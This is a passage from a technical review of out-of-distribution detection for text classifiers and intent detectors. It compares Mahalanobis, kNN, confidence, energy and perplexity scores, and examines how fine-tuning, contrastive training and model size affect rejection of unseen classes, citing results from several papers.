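Mahalanobis distance allows a stricter test, because neither a shared offset nor a few oversized dimensions can affect it. Suppose we replace every embedding z with Az + b, where A is any invertible matrix and b is any fixed vector. Each class mean μ_c becomes Aμ_c + b, and the covariance matrix Σ becomes AΣAᵀ. The new distance is

(A(z − μ_c))ᵀ (AΣAᵀ)⁻¹ (A(z − μ_c)) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

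which is the old one. The vector b disappears when we subtract the mean, and A cancels against the inverse of the covariance.

We can choose b to remove the shared offset and A to shrink the dimensions that dominate cosine similarity. This removes the cone but leaves every text's Mahalanobis distance unchanged. Frozen RoBERTa-base had a Mahalanobis AUROC of only 0.550 on unseen news classes, and it would still have 0.550 after this change, so a shared cone alone cannot explain the failure.

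The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much the cone matters in Liu and colleagues' comparison. After fine-tuning on the Banking intents, LLaMA-7B's AUROC was 0.171 higher than RoBERTa-large's with cosine distance and 0.137 higher with Mahalanobis distance. About four fifths of the gap therefore remained with Mahalanobis distance, which ignores offsets and scaling.

These arguments assume a reliable covariance matrix, which requires enough texts. In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa on five examples of each known intent in ROSTD. Estimating the 768-dimensional covariance from those 60 texts gave an AUROC of 0.850. The AUROC rose to 0.989 when they kept the same fine-tuned model but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 texts, with most of the improvement coming from the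 first 400.

With so few texts, the covariance matrix has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudo-inverse, performs poorly. Talur and colleagues blended the matrix with one that gives every dimension the same variance. On SNIPS, with 25 training texts, this raised the AUROC from 0.766 to 0.902. On CLINC150, with 750 texts, it made almost no difference (0.943 against 0.948). However, the blended matrix no longer cancels A, so oversized dimensions can influence the distance again.

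A shortage of texts probably doesn't explain the news result, because News Category is a large collection, but it may well affect the LLaMA results. Liu and colleagues computed their scores from the validation set, which in CLINC150 normally has 20 texts per intent, so half a domain would supply about 150. That is far fewer than the number of dimensions in the embeddings, which is 4,096 for LLaMA-7B and 8,192 for LLaMA-65B. Mahalanobis distance might have done better with more texts, so its near-tie with cosine distance is poor evidence that LLaMA's embeddings need no rescaling.

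### Several changes at once

LLaMA-7B is also far from isotropic. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine similarity between −0.03 and 0.03 about 95% of the time, so its average similarities of 0.47 to 0.55 still indicate a strong shared component. Despite the wider cone, its embeddings of known and unseen banking intents mix together in Liu and colleagues' two-dimensional plot. Such plots can exaggerate overlap, but 58.7% of the unseen requests were also accepted as known, which is consistent with the plot.

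Part of the contrast with RoBERTa may come from the choice of token. Detectors usually take RoBERTa's vector from the start-of-text marker, which is the same in every text, whereas Liu and colleagues take LLaMA's from the last token. Timkey and van Schijndel found that pairs of first-position tokens had an average similarity above 0.99 in layers 2 to 11 of RoBERTa, compared with 0.564 for tokens elsewhere. If Liu and colleagues used the start marker for RoBERTa, their 0.999 reflects that position as much as the model.

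The two models also differ in size, training data and training objective. RoBERTa fills in hidden words using the text on both sides, while LLaMA predicts the next word from the text before it. Predicting from left to right doesn't by itself produce a wider cone. *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* (2021) found that GPT-2 and XLNet were far more anisotropic than BERT and ELECTRA, which use the text on both sides. Larger size doesn't guarantee a wider cone either. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compared the vocabulary tables of six large recent models and found that GPT-OSS-120B was about 60 times as anisotropic as the next most anisotropic model.

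Comparing LLaMA models with one another removes some of these differences. But Liu and colleagues measured anisotropy only for the 7B model, so there is no evidence that a wider cone explains why the 65B model detects unseen intents better. Meta also trained the 30B and 65B models on 1.4 trillion tokens and the two smaller models on 1 trillion, so size is not the only difference between them.

The improvement is also uneven. On Banking, the cosine AUROC rose by only 0.019 from 7B to 30B and by 0.046 from 30B to 65B. The Mahalanobis AUROC was slightly lower at 30B than at 7B. Liu and colleagues describe a "dramatic performance surge" at 65B, but one model at that size isn't enough to tell whether a threshold exists or this model happened to suit these intents. All four models date from 2023.

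A perfectly even spread of embedding directions (full isotropy) is not clearly desirable either. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites work showing that it can conflict with clustering, and a distance-based detector needs known texts to form clusters. Detection depends on whether unseen classes fall outside those clusters, which the average similarity between random texts does not measure.

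### Newer language models

*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) compared the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's language model Gemma 2. Its main detector uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each layer's vector as a long list of features, most of them zero, and keeps the ten strongest features per layer. The detector learns from ID texts which features tend to follow which from one layer to the next, then classifies texts with unusual transitions as OOD, without measuring distances. The paper also tested a likelihood ratio, which compares a text's probability under the original model and under a fine-tuned copy.

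| Test, AUROC | Transitions, 2B | Transitions, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, mean of four splits | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| ROSTD | 0.953 | 0.945 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| SNIPS | 0.970 | 0.900 | 0.975 | 0.980 |
| CLINC150 | 0.739 | 0.836 | 0.866 | 0.849 |

The larger model did better in only two of the eight comparisons. Its clearest advantage was on CLINC150 with the transition score. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that the features are too coarse to separate 150 specific intents and that the larger model partly makes up for this. Both models used dictionaries of about 16,000 features, which may have limited the 9B model more than the smaller one in the other comparisons. These results cover only two model sizes, but they don't support a general rule that larger models detect new classes better.

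Some of the remaining errors come from stories that fit both classes, not from the model. With business news as the only known class, the science and technology stories that the detector accepted most confidently were mostly about technology companies' earnings, such as "Gateway Reports Smaller Quarterly Loss".

### Sentence encoders trained on pairs of texts

Sentence encoders usually get contrastive training, which pulls the embeddings of matching texts together and pushes the rest apart. Supervised training takes the matches from labelled pairs, while unsupervised training matches two slightly different embeddings of the same text.

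In *Text-ADBench*, Xiao and Fan (2025) measured the effect of both on language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They treated some classes of a dataset as normal and others as anomalies, and averaged the AUROC over ten detection methods. The table compares BERT-large, three versions of LLaMA-3-8B and an OpenAI embedding model. The first LLaMA-3 version in the table had extra training in word prediction only. Every column except OpenAI's uses averaged token vectors.

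| Normal classes | BERT-large | LLaMA-3, word prediction | LLaMA-3, unsupervised contrastive | LLaMA-3, supervised contrastive | OpenAI 3-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DBPedia class, mean of five tests | 0.835 | 0.832 | 0.834 | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Two Reuters news classes | 0.803 | 0.852 | 0.865 | 0.922 | 0.921 |
| Psychology abstracts | 0.482 | 0.459 | 0.424 | 0.636 | 0.633 |
| 19 of the 20 newsgroups | 0.549 | 0.568 | 0.487 | 0.601 | 0.518 |

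LLaMA-3 has more than 20 times as many parameters as BERT-large, but without contrastive training it was no better on DBPedia and only somewhat better on Reuters. Supervised contrastive training improved LLaMA-3 on all four tests. This suggests that the training objective matters more than size, at least among these models.

The unsupervised version pushes unrelated texts apart without any labels, so it should have helped consistently if crowding in the cone were the main problem. On the DBPedia tests, it raised LLaMA-2's average AUROC from 0.750 to 0.875, left LLaMA-3's almost unchanged and lowered Mistral-7B's from 0.830 to 0.777. Xiao and Fan did not measure anisotropy, so these results can't settle whether crowding is the main problem.

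Contrastive training has limits too. With Mistral, the supervised version lowered the newsgroup AUROC from 0.646 to 0.509, which is close to chance. The anomalies in that test are advertisements from the "for sale" group, and the other groups also discuss many of the advertised goods, such as computer parts. An encoder that groups texts by subject may place an advertisement for a hard disk among the hardware posts, where its distance score would be too low to flag it as an anomaly.

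A very small encoder can do well at intent detection. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection*, used a frozen MiniLM sentence encoder with 22 million parameters that had been trained contrastively on sentence pairs. They divided each known intent into two clusters and drew a boundary around each cluster, based on how far its training texts lay from its centre. The detector rejects any text outside all the boundaries. It measures distance using a simplified Mahalanobis distance that rescales each dimension separately.

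Xu and colleagues report F1, which combines the precision and recall of rejections into one number. With half the intents known, F1 was 88.2% on Banking77, 89.7% on StackOverflow (short programming questions in 20 classes) and 92.0% on CLINC150. When they replaced MiniLM with SmolLM, a word-prediction model with 135 million parameters, F1 fell to 77.6%, 55.7% and 78.7%, respectively. MiniLM, the smaller model, also had a higher F1 when a quarter or three quarters of the intents were known.

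F1 depends on the share of test texts that are OOD. With equal numbers of known and unseen texts, a detector that rejected everything would score 67%, so SmolLM's result on StackOverflow was worse than rejecting every question. Xu and colleagues also used examples of unseen intents to set the width of the boundaries, which a deployed assistant could not do. Both encoders had this advantage, so it affects the absolute scores more than the comparison. In another variant, Xu and colleagues kept MiniLM as the detector and changed only the later stages, which classify the accepted texts. This should not have affected which texts were rejected, but F1 on StackOverflow fell by as much as 13 points, so some other setting probably changed too, which weakens the comparison. That drop is larger than MiniLM's 11-point lead over SmolLM on Banking77 with half the intents known.

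## What fine-tuning on the known classes changes

Fine-tuning on the known classes makes detectors better at rejecting unseen classes from the same domain and worse at rejecting texts from other domains. Uppaal and colleagues measured both effects by fine-tuning RoBERTa-base for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and running the detectors after each epoch.

### Three training objectives

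Cross-entropy is the usual loss for training a classifier. For a text x whose correct class is y, it is

L_CE = −log [ exp(f_y(x)) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) ],

where fⱼ(x) is the classifier's raw output for class j and the sum runs over the known classes. The fraction is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. The last layer computes each raw output by multiplying the text's features by a set of weights for that class. Training therefore turns the embeddings of a class towards that class's weights and away from the others. Texts from missing classes move too, because they pass through the same network, but no term in the loss controls where they go.

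Task-adaptive pretraining (TAPT) adds a stage before cross-entropy training, in which the model continues its word-prediction training on the task's texts without their labels. This stage seems to do little for detection by itself. *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers* (2021) tested it on BERT without cross-entropy training, and the AUROC on CLINC150 rose only from 0.767 to 0.778, according to figures reproduced in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026).

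Supervised contrastive loss compares texts with one another. For a batch of N texts with embeddings zᵢ of length one, it is

L_SupCon = −Σᵢ (1 / (N·|P(i)|)) Σ_{p ∈ P(i)} log [ exp(zᵢ·z_p / τ) / Σ_{a ∈ A(i)} exp(zᵢ·z_a / τ) ].

A(i) contains every text in the batch except text i, and P(i) contains the texts in A(i) from the same class as text i. The loss falls as cosine similarity increases between texts of the same class and decreases between texts of different classes.

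The temperature τ controls how much more similar a text must be to its own class than to other classes before the loss becomes small. Suppose a text has a similarity of 0.9 with the only other text from its class and 0.5 with two texts from other classes. At τ = 0.1, its term in the loss is 0.04, so separating the texts further can barely reduce the loss. At τ = 0.7, the term is 0.76, and training continues to push the classes apart. Uppaal and colleagues combined this loss with cross-entropy and weighted the contrastive part twice as heavily.

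### From one cluster to many

The table shows how cross-entropy training changed the angles between embeddings. For News Category, the OOD texts come from unseen news classes; for 20NewsGroups, they come from RTE, a set of sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia. The last column gives how much further OOD texts lie from the nearest class mean than known texts do.

| Known data | Epochs | Angle between class means | Angle from a text to its class mean | Extra angle for OOD texts |
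|---|---|---|---|---|
| News Category | 0 | 3.1° | 9.2° | 0.1° |
| News Category | 1 | 86.4° | 38.3° | 13.3° |
| News Category | 10 | 92.0° | 23.6° | 22.2° |
| 20NewsGroups | 0 | 1.5° | 4.3° | – |
| 20NewsGroups | 1 | 89.8° | 24.3° | 26.6° |
| 20NewsGroups | 10 | 92.2° | 14.3° | 29.7° |

After one epoch, the class means were almost at right angles to one another. (The 12.2 degrees of separability given earlier for one epoch on News Category comes from a separate set of results in the same paper.) Individual texts spread out at first, then moved closer to their class means. By a rough estimate from these angles, class accounts for about 60% of the variation among known news stories after one epoch and over 80% after ten, compared with about 5% in the frozen model.

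The effect of k on kNN-distance detection also shows that fine-tuned models cluster texts by class. 20NewsGroups has roughly 400 to 600 training texts per class. With fine-tuned models, detection stayed strong until k reached that size, then got worse because the k-th neighbour of a known text had to come from another class. Detection did not drop this way with the frozen model, which has a single cluster for the whole domain.

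Uppaal and colleagues suggest that OOD texts from other domains end up in the space between the known classes they most resemble. The angles are consistent with this for unseen news classes too. Adding the last two columns gives the approximate angle between an OOD text and the nearest class mean, which after ten epochs is 46 degrees for unseen news and 44 degrees for RTE. A point halfway between two class means that are 92 degrees apart lies 46 degrees from each. However, these angles are averages, so a mixture of texts inside the clusters and texts far from all of them could produce the same figures.

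### Ten epochs on two tests

The next table gives detection results for the same two models. Each pair of numbers is AUROC and FPR95, and accuracy is the share of known-class texts that the model classifies correctly.

| Epochs | News accuracy | Unseen news, kNN | Unseen news, Mahalanobis | Newsgroup accuracy | RTE, kNN | RTE, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.816, 84.5% | 0.550, 93.9% | – | 1.000, 0% | 1.000, 0% |
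| 1 | 74.5% | 0.927, 48.1% | 0.829, 62.6% | 79.1% | 0.934, 33.2% | 0.961, 22.1% |
| 3 | 84.2% | 0.934, 44.6% | 0.867, 54.7% | 84.0% | 0.931, 34.4% | 0.957, 22.9% |
| 5 | 87.2% | 0.927, 47.3% | 0.872, 52.5% | 84.3% | 0.928, 36.7% | 0.953, 24.3% |
| 10 | 89.0% | 0.924, 48.9% | 0.887, 47.9% | 85.8% | 0.922, 41.0% | 0.945, 28.5% |

Most of the change in both directions came in the first epoch. After ten epochs, fine-tuning had removed nearly all of the advantage that a change of domain gives a detector, with kNN AUROCs of 0.924 for unseen news and 0.922 for RTE.

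The detector is still weak on news after fine-tuning. In the earlier example of 10,000 queries, 200 of them from unseen classes, the frozen model with kNN distance caught 31 of the 200. The fine-tuned model would catch about 102, with the same 490 false alarms. About one in six flagged queries would then be from an unseen class.

The training objective made little difference on news. kNN FPR95 was about 44% for all three objectives after the third epoch, and after the tenth it ranged from 46.5% with supervised contrastive loss to 51.3% with TAPT.

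Scores computed from the classifier's output also improved with training, but still performed worse than the distance-based scores. On unseen news, the FPR95 of maximum softmax probability (MSP) fell from 79.4% after one epoch to 67.6% after ten. The FPR95 of the energy score, which combines the raw outputs for all the classes, fell from 70.5% to 54.1%.

### Why the same training helps and hurts

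Fine-tuning moves unseen news stories and RTE sentences to similar positions relative to the class means, but their starting positions differ. In the frozen model's embedding space, unseen news stories lie among the known ones, so a position between the class clusters formed by training makes them easier to detect. RTE sentences start entirely outside the newsgroup posts, but after training some land close enough to a class cluster to pass as known.

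These moves probably depend on different features. Frozen embeddings can separate RTE from newsgroup posts by length and style, but all twenty newsgroups share those features, so they do little to help the classifier, which has to be trained to recognise subjects. A news sentence about a rocket launch can therefore end up near posts from the space newsgroup, even though its length and style are very different. Unseen news stories differ from the known ones mainly in subject, and training on other news subjects amplifies that difference.

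Uppaal and colleagues also took the embedding from one layer closer to the classifier's output. Mahalanobis FPR95 rose from 28.5% to 37.3% on RTE, but only from 47.9% to 49.0% on unseen news. This fits the idea that later layers discard information about the domain and keep information about the subject.

The average angles don't show all of the damage. Between the first and tenth epochs, the extra angle for RTE sentences grew from 26.6 to 29.7 degrees, yet the detector accepted more of them as known. The typical RTE sentence had moved further from the known texts relative to its nearest class, but more of the atypical ones were passing the threshold.

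The loss of domain information is clearest in a sentiment classifier. Ten epochs of cross-entropy training on IMDB increased the angle between its two class means from 0.6 to 130 degrees. The share of SST-2 sentences that passed as IMDB reviews under Mahalanobis distance rose from 0.4% to 61.8%. Both datasets contain film reviews with the same two labels, so a good sentiment classifier should treat a positive SST-2 sentence much like a positive IMDB review.

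The gain on news may not carry over to an assistant with very few classes. Training on only domestic and international transfers will amplify the features that separate those two classes, such as country names, and these may not help to detect a balance question. Relative Mahalanobis distance has the same limitation.

### What early stopping buys

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping training early to keep more of the frozen model's detection ability. On IMDB, this barely lowers accuracy, which was 93.8% after one epoch and 93.9% after ten, while Mahalanobis FPR95 on SST-2 rose from 25.4% to 61.8%. On 20NewsGroups, stopping after one epoch would keep FPR95 on RTE at 22.1% instead of 28.5%, but would lower accuracy by nearly seven points.

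For unseen news classes, the best stopping point depends on the score. kNN distance detected them best after three epochs, with an FPR95 of 44.6%, but the classifier was then nearly five points less accurate than after ten. Mahalanobis distance, MSP and the energy score all detected them better after ten epochs than after three. Developers can measure accuracy on the known classes during training, but they need examples of the unseen classes to tell which epoch is best for detection.

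A single epoch of fine-tuning ended perfect cross-domain detection, raising FPR95 on RTE from 0% to 22.1%. Developers could keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and reject any text that either it or the fine-tuned model flags. This would require running two models, and if each threshold accepts 95% of known texts, together they could reject up to 10% of them.

### Mahalanobis distance on fine-tuned embeddings

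Fine-tuned models detect out-of-distribution inputs much better on some intent datasets than on news. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection*, Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned RoBERTa on three of these intent datasets and averaged the results over ten runs.

| Dataset | MSP, AUROC | MSP, FPR95 | Mahalanobis, AUROC | Mahalanobis, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
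| CLINC150 | 0.971 | 12.5% | 0.984 | 7.3% |
| ROSTD | 0.993 | 1.8% | 0.998 | 1.0% |
| SNIPS, held-out intents | 0.953 | 18.2% | 0.976 | 11.2% |

On CLINC150, Chen and colleagues' frozen RoBERTa-base accepted 73.3% of the OOD queries with Mahalanobis distance. The set-ups differ in more than fine-tuning, but minor differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Podolskiy and colleagues trace the result to the shape of the fine-tuned embeddings. The means of the 150 known intents were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. The known queries lay close to these means, with an average similarity of 0.96. Since 150 means span at most 150 directions, the known queries vary little in the remaining directions of the embedding space.

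Even a small displacement in one of those directions adds a large amount to the Mahalanobis distance. Podolskiy and colleagues plotted each direction's contribution for every test query. In the fine-tuned model, contributions beyond the first 150 directions were clearly larger for OOD queries than for known ones. The frozen model showed no such pattern.

In Ren and colleagues' image experiment, by contrast, only the high-variance directions separated unseen objects from known ones. The useful directions evidently depend on the model and the data, so a rule that keeps only the highest-variance directions, or only the lowest, could discard them.

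The remaining errors were mostly queries close to a known intent. CLINC150 has an intent for sending text messages, and the detector accepted "read my friend's text message" as an example of it. Other errors came from wrong labels, such as a weather forecast request marked OOD although weather is a known intent.

On SNIPS, the FPR95 of 11.2% had a standard deviation of 10.5 points, because the result depended heavily on which intents were held out. Detection was much worse when the split separated two related intents, such as searching for film screenings and searching for creative works. *Text Meets Topology* (2025), a benchmark for texts connected in networks, tests this deliberately. It holds out 10% to 40% of the classes at random, by separating similar classes, or by choosing the classes least like the known ones.

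A fine-tuned model with a good AUROC can still miss many out-of-scope queries in practice. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, report that a fine-tuned RoBERTa caught only 58.1% of the out-of-scope queries in CLINC150. With Podolskiy and colleagues' Mahalanobis score, a threshold that accepts 95% of known queries would catch 92.7%. Much of this difference probably comes from the rule for rejecting a query.

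### Contrastive training and sentence parts

If compact, well-separated classes help detection, a loss that enforces them directly should help more. Zhou and colleagues tested this on RoBERTa-large with supervised contrastive loss and with a margin-based loss of their own. They argue that the supervised version stops pushing classes apart once they are moderately well separated. Theirs uses squared straight-line distances between embeddings h that keep their original length:

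- Each pair of texts from the same class adds ‖hᵢ − h_p‖², so training pulls them together.
- Each pair from different classes adds max(0, ξ − ‖hᵢ − h_n‖²), so training pushes them apart until their squared distance reaches the margin ξ.

The margin is the largest squared distance between any two same-class texts in the batch. The loss therefore penalizes any pair from different classes that is closer together than the most distant same-class pair. Zhou and colleagues added this loss to cross-entropy, as they did with supervised contrastive loss.

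When the OOD texts came from other datasets, the margin-based loss lowered the average Mahalanobis FPR95 from 7.3% to 1.7%, while supervised contrastive loss raised it to 10.5%. Zhou and colleagues then held out one randomly chosen class from 20NewsGroups and one from TREC-10, which sorts questions by the type of answer they seek, and averaged the results over five trials.

| Training and score | TREC-10, AUROC | TREC-10, FPR95 | 20NewsGroups, AUROC | 20NewsGroups, FPR95 |
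|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 0.737 | 56.5% | 0.764 | 80.7% |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 0.755 | 56.1% | 0.772 | 74.1% |
| With margin-based loss, MSP | 0.641 | 66.4% | 0.746 | 82.0% |
| With margin-based loss, Mahalanobis | 0.766 | 61.3% | 0.785 | 72.7% |

The large cross-domain gain almost disappeared under semantic shift. No combination reached an AUROC of 0.80, and on TREC-10 the margin-based loss raised FPR95 with both scores. One likely reason is that 20NewsGroups has several closely related groups, such as those on different kinds of computer hardware. If one is left out, training pulls the others into tight clusters, but posts from the missing group may still fall inside one of those clusters.

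The missing difference may lie in one part of a sentence. In *Semantic Role Labeling Guided Out-of-distribution Detection*, Zou, Guo and colleagues (2023) use a separate program to find who acts, the verb, and what the action affects. Their method, SRLOOD, averages the token vectors for each part and joins the three averages to the embedding of the whole sentence. Training combines cross-entropy and the margin-based loss with an extra task, in which the model identifies the role of a part with some of its content masked.

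This could suit the banking example, since "make a transfer" and "what is in my accounts" differ in both the verb and its object. But Zou and colleagues tested only pairs of different datasets, so we don't know whether sentence parts help with missing classes. On those pairs, average Mahalanobis FPR95 fell from Zhou and colleagues' 1.7% to 0.8%. Even this small gain may be too optimistic, because Zou and colleagues say they chose settings by performance on the test sets.

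### Fine-tuning larger language models

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write the name of the correct class after each text. This generative training maximises

p(class name | x) = Πᵢ p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where t₁, t₂ and so on are the tokens of the class name. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The table gives results on CLINC150's Banking and Travel domains, with half the intents known. Each pair of numbers is AUROC and FPR95.

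| Training texts per intent | Banking accuracy | Banking, cosine | Banking, Mahalanobis | Travel accuracy | Travel, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (frozen) | – | 0.891, 58.7% | 0.896, 56.8% | – | 0.887, 73.8% |
| 1 | 58.9% | 0.905, 51.0% | 0.500, 100% | 52.6% | 0.910, 48.1% |
| 5 | 88.2% | 0.962, 25.5% | 0.863, 61.4% | 96.4% | 0.974, 14.8% |
| 10 | 94.9% | 0.968, 15.7% | 0.937, 42.4% | 98.4% | 0.982, 7.8% |
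| All | 97.3% | 0.964, 14.7% | 0.958, 23.1% | 99.1% | 0.978, 4.9% |

Fine-tuning on five texts per intent produced most of the AUROC improvement with cosine distance, although FPR95 kept falling as more texts were added. When fine-tuned on all the training texts, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted fewer requests with unseen intents than the frozen 65-billion-parameter model.

Liu and colleagues reduced the validation set to the same number of examples, which also limited the detector's reference texts. With one text per intent, Mahalanobis distance failed completely because each text was its own class mean, making the estimated covariance zero. Cosine distance doesn't need a covariance estimate, so it is safer when examples are scarce.

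Fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached an AUROC of 0.793 on Banking with cosine distance and 0.821 with Mahalanobis distance, worse than LLaMA-7B before any fine-tuning. Both scores are also far below the 0.984 that Podolskiy and colleagues reported for RoBERTa on the whole of CLINC150, where most out-of-scope queries have nothing to do with banking. In the Banking test, every unseen request is about banking.

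Generative training also seems to avoid much of the cross-domain damage. With newsgroup posts as ID, LLaMA-7B's cosine AUROC on other datasets was 0.998 before fine-tuning and 0.993 after. To test whether the objective was responsible, Liu and colleagues trained a second version with an ordinary classifier in place of the word-prediction layer. Its OOD detection was consistently worse, especially with distance-based scores, and declined as training continued. They ran this comparison only with SST-2 as ID and other datasets as OOD, so it doesn't show that generative training is better for detecting unseen intents.

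Newer frozen models have narrowed the gap to fine-tuned ones. Barkley and colleagues tested frozen Qwen3 models on CLINC150 using the Mahalanobis distance from the mean of all known texts, ignoring class labels. The AUROC rose from 0.856 with 0.6 billion parameters to 0.903 with 4 billion. A more elaborate detector, which trains a small diffusion model on the embeddings, scored almost the same. The best BERT model in their comparison reached 0.821 after further training.

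Barkley and colleagues conclude that strong frozen models can match or beat methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. Their comparison on CLINC150 doesn't support the claim about labels, because none of the further-trained BERT models was trained on the intent labels. Podolskiy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base, a much smaller model than Qwen3-4B, on those labels, and it reached 0.973 on the same dataset.

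## Classifier confidence and text likelihood as scores

A detector can use the probabilities that a classifier gives to the known classes, or the probability that a language model gives to the text, instead of measuring distances. Classifier confidence tends to work better when only the class changes, and text probability tends to work better when the style or source changes. Comparing the probabilities from two language models avoids some of the weaknesses of using one.

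### Confidence and energy

Maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the probability of the classifier's most likely class. If fⱼ(x) is the raw output for class j, then

MSP(x) = maxⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)) / Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

The energy score uses the same outputs without dividing by their total:

E(x) = log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)).

With this sign convention, a high score indicates a familiar text. In papers that define energy as the negative of this quantity, high energy indicates an out-of-distribution (OOD) input.

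The logarithm of MSP equals the largest raw output minus E(x), so MSP depends only on the differences between outputs. Suppose the transfer assistant's two outputs are 8 and 3 for one message and 3 and −2 for another. MSP is 0.993 for both, while the energy scores are 8.0 and 3.0. If unfamiliar texts lower all the outputs equally, only the energy score changes. This may be why energy did better than MSP on Uppaal and colleagues' unseen news classes.

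Some detectors divide the raw outputs by a temperature before computing MSP, and Gangal and colleagues also tried temperatures above the usual value of 1. Changing the temperature can change how texts rank when there are many classes, but not when there are two, because two-class MSP depends only on the size of the gap between the outputs, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps their order.

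### Text probability and perplexity

A language model that reads from left to right gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(x) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

Perplexity replaces the sum with an average over the T tokens:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)).

If a four-token text has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.2, their product is 0.0025 and the perplexity is about 4.5. The model's average uncertainty per token is then the same as for a choice among 4.5 equally likely tokens, so low perplexity means the text is familiar. Arora and colleagues' perplexity formula has no minus sign, so it gives the reciprocal of perplexity, and high values mean the text is familiar.

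### Which features affect each score

Arora and colleagues use their division of a text into semantic features s and background features b to predict where each score will fail. By Bayes' rule,

p(y | x) ∝ p(x | y) p(y) = p(s | y) p(b | y) p(y) ∝ p(s | y) p(y).

The last step drops p(b | y) because the background is assumed to look the same in every class, so it multiplies the score of each class by the same amount. A classifier's confidence then depends only on s. Text probability depends on both:

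log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b).

If only s shifts, the second term has the same distribution for in-distribution (ID) and OOD texts and just adds noise. If only b shifts, that term carries all the information, and confidence misses it. (Splitting p(x | y) into two factors also requires s and b to be independent within each class, which is slightly more than the paper assumes.)

By this argument, classifier confidence should detect same-domain shift better than text likelihood does, but it relies only on features that separate the known classes. If the transfer assistant has learned that a message without country names or foreign currencies is a domestic transfer, it may well assign that label to a question about an account balance with high confidence.

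### A simulation with known features

Arora and colleagues tested the prediction on simulated data with known distributions, so the detectors could use the exact class probabilities and density rather than estimates. Each point has 200 dimensions, of which 40 are semantic and 160 are background in the semantic-shift test. Both known classes are Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every dimension. One class has a mean of +1 in the semantic dimensions and the other has a mean of −1, while both have a mean of 0 in the background dimensions.

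The semantic shift is controlled by an overlap rate r, the share of the known classes' semantic features that the OOD classes also have. By this definition, a larger r means a weaker shift, although the paper states the opposite. The results fit the definition, since both scores were near chance when all the features were shared (r = 1) and near perfect when none were (r = 0). Between these extremes, confidence was generally the better score.

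Suppose the OOD classes keep 20 of the 40 semantic features and have 20 new ones in dimensions that were previously background. A rough calculation then gives an AUROC of about 0.99 for confidence and 0.90 for density. Confidence does better because it adds up only the 40 dimensions that matter to the classifier, while density also includes random variation from the other 160.

The advantage depends on the OOD classes losing features of the known classes. If they kept all 40 features and added 40 new ones, confidence would fall to chance, while density would still reach about 0.90. The paper calls this background shift, and its simulations showed the same pattern, with confidence staying at chance no matter how far the OOD points moved. A balance question could resemble either case.

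### Results on real text

For real text, Arora and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base as a classifier for MSP and GPT-2 small as a language model for perplexity. The models are similar in size, with 110 and 117 million parameters respectively. The table gives AUROCs from some of their tests, including results for the word-count classifier that they trained on both ID and OOD texts and called an "oracle".

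| ID texts | OOD texts | Perplexity | MSP | Word counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five News Category classes | The other 36 classes | 0.602 | 0.789 | 0.720 |
| Four DBPedia classes | The other ten classes | 0.754 | 0.888 | 0.996 |
| SST-2 film reviews | IMDB film reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 | 1.000 |
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.998 |
| IMDB film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 0.779 | 0.671 | 1.000 |
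| MNLI sentence pairs | RTE sentence pairs | 0.680 | 0.765 | 0.967 |

MSP was better on both tests with unseen classes. Perplexity was better on 11 of the 12 pairs of datasets that share a task but come from different sources; the exception was MNLI with RTE. The news result was almost unchanged with larger versions of both models, so model size alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall there.

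Low AUROCs for MSP on the review pairs are not necessarily failures. The classifier trained on SST-2 was 94.4% accurate on Yelp reviews, slightly better than on SST-2 itself, and a well-calibrated classifier should be equally confident on texts it classifies equally well.

In the comparison on unseen classes, the RoBERTa classifier was trained with class labels, while GPT-2 was trained on the same texts without them. Part of MSP's lead may therefore come from the labels rather than the kind of score.

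MSP beat the word-count classifier on news, even though the classifier learned from 80% of the test texts with their ID or OOD labels, so the classifier's score can't be an upper bound. The classifier adds up evidence from individual words, ignores their order, and starts with no knowledge of which words have similar meanings. A pretrained model fine-tuned on the same labelled texts would give a better estimate of the upper bound, but its score wouldn't be a guaranteed upper bound either.

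### Small edits and repeated phrases

Another test used IMDB reviews that annotators had edited as little as possible to reverse their sentiment. With the original collection as ID, the AUROC was 0.535 for perplexity, 0.637 for MSP and 0.775 for the word-count classifier.

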